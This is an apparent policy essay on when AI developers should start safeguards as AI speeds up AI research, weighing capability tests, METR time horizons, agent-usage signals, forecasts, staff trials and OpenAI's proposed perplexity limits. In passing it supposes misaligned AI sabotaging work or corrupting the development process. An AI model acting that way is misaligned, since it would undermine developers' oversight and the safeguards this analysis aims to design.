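Forethought suggests giving a new model ten AI research tasks to carry out by itself. If it can't do five of them, the developer can argue that the model won't significantly accelerate research, though it might still raise the pace by 50%. The test only has to make it very implausible that a model could fail and yet triple the pace of software progress, so it doesn't have to measure the speedup. The developer should give the model the best available tools, because a poor setup could hide what it can do.

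A test like this will produce false alarms, since a model could do five tasks well and still be of little use for the rest of research. Forethought accepts these false alarms and suggests starting with easy tasks, then writing harder ones as models get close to passing. This works only if someone can write hard enough tasks. By August 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated its best task-based tests, so the company had to rely more on judgment and the measured pace.

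A limit on METR's time horizon would avoid the need to pick ten tasks. Critics of OpenAI's red line have suggested halting when a model's 50% horizon reaches two months (roughly 330 hours of work), about the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly everything in the test.

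If the horizon doubles every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, it will reach two months in about September 2027. If it started at 66 hours, the two-month limit would apply in November 2026, and if it started at 5.3 hours, in February 2028. The date could therefore vary by 15 months. September 2027 is also ten months after Anthropic decided that it had met its test of pace. A capability test acts early only if the developer sets the limit low enough, and two months would have been too high for Anthropic.

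Two reanalyses of METR's data add to the doubt about any fixed limit. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, a trigger set at a fixed limit would then fire nearly five months too early or too late. It also finds that the doubling time is much more reliable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

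*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly increases with task length. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that set a limit by extending the trend from short tasks could misjudge how soon a model would reach it.

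The abilities that matter most may be the hardest to test. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. They had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

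A ten-task test of AI research could therefore give opposite results depending on which tasks were chosen. The best models might pass easily if a computer could check the answers to all ten tasks, but fail if five of the tasks required deciding what was worth measuring. The second version is probably closer to what limits research now, but it needs expert graders, who are slow and may disagree.

### Benchmark hours and working hours

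Naam's comparison shows that models can reliably complete much longer tasks on benchmarks than in ordinary work. Naam estimates that the best models of September 1, 2026 could complete 26.7-hour benchmark tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times the length that OpenAI observed in its own staff's work and 177 times the length that Google observed, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam matches the estimates to the models that the two companies were measuring. Even at these smaller ratios, a benchmark horizon of one eight-hour day would correspond to about 12 to 15 minutes of reliable work.

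Naam argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because their developers need answers they can grade mechanically. Researchers at OpenAI, by contrast, ask agents for help with unfinished code, vague goals and undocumented systems. A trigger that fires when agents can complete a full day of benchmark work might therefore produce years of false alarms, even if the threshold sounds cautious.

The gap may make agents look less useful than they are. Some requests in the companies' data may have been impossible to complete as written, and 80% is a demanding standard. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is enough to save a researcher time if checking the result is quick. A capability trigger should use the level of reliability at which staff would delegate work, which depends on how long they need to spot a failure.

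### A lower threshold for observed pace

Forethought's plan to act at 2× when the danger is at 3× still measures pace but lowers the threshold. By the delay formula, if research jumps from its ordinary pace to 3×, a 3× threshold measured over a full year is met after 12 months, a 2× threshold after six, and a 1.5× threshold after three. The progress made before the threshold is met falls from 36 baseline months to 18 and then to 9.

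Triggers that act earlier give more false alarms. In the earlier example, a developer gets a score every two months, with a typical error of 2 points and a baseline pace of 14 points a year. Suppose its trigger applies whenever the slope of the latest six months of scores exceeds the threshold. If the pace has not changed, a 2× threshold gives a false alarm about 0.5% of the time, and a 1.5× threshold about 10% of the time. If the pace has doubled, the 2× threshold catches it only 50% of the time, and the 1.5× threshold 90% of the time. With four months of scores, the 1.5× threshold catches a doubling 79% of the time but gives a false alarm 21% of the time.

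Anthropic's history suggests that a lower threshold could save more time than this. Its April 2026 estimate for Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86× to 4.3×, so a 1.5× threshold would have applied seven months before Anthropic's determination. However, the company might then have spent the previous winter deciding whether it had passed 1.5×.

### Usage signals

A developer can measure agent activity daily, without waiting for a new model to finish training. For example, a trigger could apply when agents run for more hours than the research staff work. OpenAI's agents passed that point in June 2026, and by mid-August they ran 3.1 hours for every hour the research staff worked. Nothing measured at OpenAI by then had come near the fivefold pace in the company's lagging indicator.

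However, nobody knows what ratio corresponds to doubled research progress. OpenAI's ratio passed 1, 2 and 3 within a few months, so a developer that set its limit slightly too high or too low would reach it only weeks late or early. But the ratio could reach 10 without much effect on progress if agents mostly ran experiments that weren't worth a person's time. OpenAI also notes that its figures cover most but not all use of agents, because its researchers' tools change quickly. A limit on hours would need a definition that still applies when the tools change.

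The kind of work agents do may be a better signal than the amount. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produced. If that share rose to a tenth, it would suggest that agents were starting to take over one of the steps that now limit research, even if total agent-hours stayed the same.

A developer could also have AI read the records of agents' sessions and estimate how long a person would have needed for the same work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists this among the methods it is exploring, since timing people no longer works well when they run several agents at once. A developer could do this weekly, and no researcher would have to give up AI. The estimates would overstate speedup, because they would include a lot of work that nobody would have done by hand.

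Usage signals suit safeguards against unnoticed errors and sabotage, because the harm these cause depends on how much work AI does. They can't help with a model that hardly anyone has used yet.

### Forecasts of the next model's effect

Of the alternatives, only a forecast could trigger safeguards before a model exists. Forethought recommends that developers predict their pace of software progress, including how fast it would be if they devoted all their resources to improving capabilities, or trained a model with ten times as much computing power. If a developer expected a training run of a certain size to produce a model that tripled the developer's pace, a regulator could, for example, require stronger security before anyone started a run that large.

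Developers already make such forecasts, including those Anthropic shared with METR. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be near full automation by the end of that year.

The record of such forecasts is poor, even over short periods. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The record was then about five hours, and in February Opus 4.6 reached about 12. Cotra wrote in early March that the forecasts already felt much too conservative. Greenblatt's forecast for Anthropic's speedup was also too low. Other forecasts have been far too high when applied to real work. The task lengths implied by *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress, are more than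 100 times what Naam finds at OpenAI and Google.

A policy can allow for this by stating how likely the outcome must be. A developer that waits until a doubling is more likely than not will act late whenever its forecasters underestimate the acceleration, as they did in 2026. One that acts at a 20% chance will act sooner, but will more often act when no doubling follows. Anthropic's "observe or expect" does not specify a probability. The developer should also keep its old forecasts and publish how they turned out, since otherwise it could rely on whichever forecaster expected the least acceleration.

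### A trial with a small group

Before giving a model to its whole staff, a developer could lend it to a few dozen people and measure the effect on their output. Suppose 40 researchers each spend two weeks with the old model and two with the new one, in random order. If a person's output typically varies by a factor of about two from week to week, the trial would measure the gain to within about 25%.

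That is precise enough to be useful. If the old model already lets researchers do six times as much as they could without AI, the overall pace in Cotra's simple model, where research needs chips as well as labor, is (1 + √6) / 2, or 1.7×. If the trial then finds that the new model lets researchers do twice as much as the old one does, the developer can expect a pace of about 2.2×, with a range from 2.1× to 2.4×. It would learn in about a month that a full rollout would probably take it past 2×. An error in the measured gain becomes smaller when the developer converts it into pace, because the formula takes a square root.

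The model used for the conversion could be wrong, and running a trial can't show whether it is. Four weeks is also very little time for staff to learn what to delegate, let alone rebuild their tools, so a trial might show a gain of 1.3× from an AI model that doubles output six months later. A developer could partly correct for this by choosing its heaviest users of agents, who have the least to learn, and by repeating the trial after two or three months. Forethought proposes that a developer that decides to go ahead also specify a further test or trial result that would make it pause.

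Output is also hard to measure, since neither hours worked nor the number of experiments measures it reliably. Managers could grade a sample of each fortnight's results without knowing which model the researcher had used. This would take a lot of work, but the trial involves only 40 people.

### Duties that apply to every new model

The last alternative is to have no trigger. Anthropic must already publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not its models have crossed a threshold. A developer could similarly promise to keep complete logs of AI-written work, store every new model's weights under strong security, and have people review a fixed share of what agents do.

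Such duties can't come too late, and no one can postpone them by disputing a measurement. They especially suit logs, because a developer can't create those afterward. Another reason, from Forethought, is that misaligned AI could begin to corrupt the development process well before research accelerates significantly, so a developer should strengthen its protections as AI contributes more.

It is hard to choose how strict to be. Security that can stop a leading state would be wasteful for a small model that any competitor could train, and a level light enough to suit every model will be too weak for the best one. OpenAI's monitoring rule for models at least as capable as Sol is a sensible compromise. It is still a kind of trigger, but most of the company's new models would meet it on the first day.

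Requiring a company to report is weaker than requiring it to protect. Anthropic published its August Risk Report on schedule and said it was below a threshold it may already have crossed. A report that comes out every few months, mostly with the same conclusion, can also become routine for its writers and readers.

### The case for observed speedup

None of these alternatives measures the pace of AI research itself. If Anthropic's staff are right that the best internal model lets them do 12 times as much, a developer that based its trigger on that figure would be preparing for a pace several times faster than the pace that followed. The observed pace reflects every bottleneck, including those no one has thought of.

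The observed pace of research also reflects gains that no one has thought to test for. Suppose a model fails all ten of Forethought's tasks but makes each of 40 minor research steps a little faster. These gains might add up to a large speedup, which a developer would see in the pace of research and perhaps nowhere else.

Measuring growth also reduces the effect of errors that scale every horizon equally. If every horizon in METR's data is too long by a factor of 2.3, a trigger set at a fixed horizon will fire months early, but the doubling time will hardly change.

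This defense is limited because developers also calculate the pace from benchmarks, and the gap Naam describes between benchmarks and real work is widening. Epoch AI adds that the three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. Tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. A faster pace on the index is therefore weaker evidence of faster research than it seems, though it is still evidence of something a finished model can do.

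The strongest reason to keep observed speedup as a trigger is that earlier triggers will sometimes fail, because a test omits an important skill, a trial is too short or a forecaster is too cautious. If the pace of research doubles and no earlier trigger has applied, the developer should begin the safeguards at once and repair the earlier triggers. This backstop doesn't require much precision, and the developer needn't first work out how much of the speedup AI caused.

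### What an earlier trigger is worth

Whether to act on an early warning depends on how likely it is to be right and on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that research really is about to accelerate, given the warning. Acting M months earlier avoids M months of harm at a cost of D a month if the warning is right, and costs F if it is wrong. The warning is worth acting on if p × M × D is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means that p must be above

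F / (F + M × D).

Suppose that each month of accelerated research without safeguards does $100 million of expected harm, net of what the safeguards would have cost that month. A false alarm costs $600 million if the developer halts training, but only $50 million if it prepares its safeguards without halting. Assume that prepared safeguards can start as soon as research speeds up. These amounts are invented, and the harm from a possible catastrophe is especially hard to price. The table gives the lowest value of p at which acting is worthwhile.

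| Early trigger | Time gained | To halt training | To prepare safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test of the finished model | 11 months | 35% | 4% |
| A usage signal | 9 months | 40% | 5% |
| A lower threshold for observed pace | 2 months | 75% | 20% |

A developer can estimate p from how its triggers have performed. Suppose one in five new models causes a real acceleration, and a test flags 90% of those models and 30% of the others. Out of 100 models, it correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 24, so p is 18 / 42, or 43%. That is just enough to justify a halt. The 1.5× threshold with four months of scores catches 79% and wrongly flags 21%, so p is about 48%. Its warning is more reliable but comes so late that it justifies only preparation.

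Suppose models improve until they all pass the test. The test then flags every model, so p falls to 20%, the same as if there were no test. A halt is no longer worthwhile, but preparation still is, by a wide margin, so the developer may as well drop the test and prepare for every new model. Saturation is therefore a good reason not to use tests to trigger drastic measures, but it does little to justify waiting until the speedup is visible before doing anything.

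The answer also depends on who bears the harm. If the developer would suffer only a tenth of it, D falls to $10 million, and halting in response to the test is justified only if p is at least 85%. A company that considered only its own costs would therefore have reason to choose a later trigger than the public would want. Compounding favors an earlier trigger, because each further month of delay does more harm than the last.

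### When a restriction applies to only one model

An early trigger usually applies to a particular model, and so do the restrictions that follow. This limits their effect, because computing power can shift to other models. According to OpenAI's August figures, when it restricted Astra, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline.

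These figures imply that Astra-class models' share of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analyzed fell from about a quarter before the restriction to about a tenth afterward. The total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that computing power stays valuable under new controls and will shift to other uses, and that people discussing pace should consider where it goes.

The restriction may have been quite successful at containing a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, which was its purpose, but it is much less clear whether it slowed research. A chip moved from Astra to a weaker model probably contributes less to research, but it still contributes something, and the resulting improvements can go into Astra's successor. OpenAI's data cover one week of reinforcement learning. Over the previous two and a half weeks, most of Astra's computing power had gone to runs meant to test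 safety and security improvements, so the restriction may have displaced some safety work.

Restrictions on a single model suit the risks of theft and sabotage, because the danger lies in that model. If the danger is that new models arrive too fast to test, the developer would have to limit its total computing power for experiments or commit to a minimum time between generations. Without one of these limits, an early trigger can take effect on time and still barely slow the arrival of new models.

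### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

A developer that slows down early on its own may also lose ground to others. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on common limits. *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

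OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen in training and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of −log(probability) for the tokens that actually come next, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In Pachocki's view, most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data.

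*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports Pachocki's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability given to the correct token rises from 37% to 47%.

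Perplexity would give one of the earliest warnings available, at least for progress that comes from pretraining, because a developer can calculate it during pretraining, before anyone has used the model for research. Using it as a trigger also requires no judgment about whether AI caused the improvement.

But a lot of progress doesn't lower perplexity. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of that gain came from training after pretraining, including training to reason, and reasoning at length before answering doesn't lower a model's perplexity. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed the acceleration of 2024. It would also give developers a reason to put more effort into later stages of training.

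The scores are also hard to compare between companies, because developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. OpenAI measured its own models on a small set of text from its private code. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests that each company start by publishing the trend within its own family of models, which would be informative even if nobody could yet compare score levels between companies.

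OpenAI's trend has recently become much steeper. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fit two lines to OpenAI's published scores and find that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

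The proposal doesn't yet contain a number. It would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, but Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where that threshold would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, which has the same form as the promises in every safety framework, but it fairly describes the proposal's current effect. If the companies wanted a first threshold at 0.70, they might have less than half a year to agree before OpenAI passed it.
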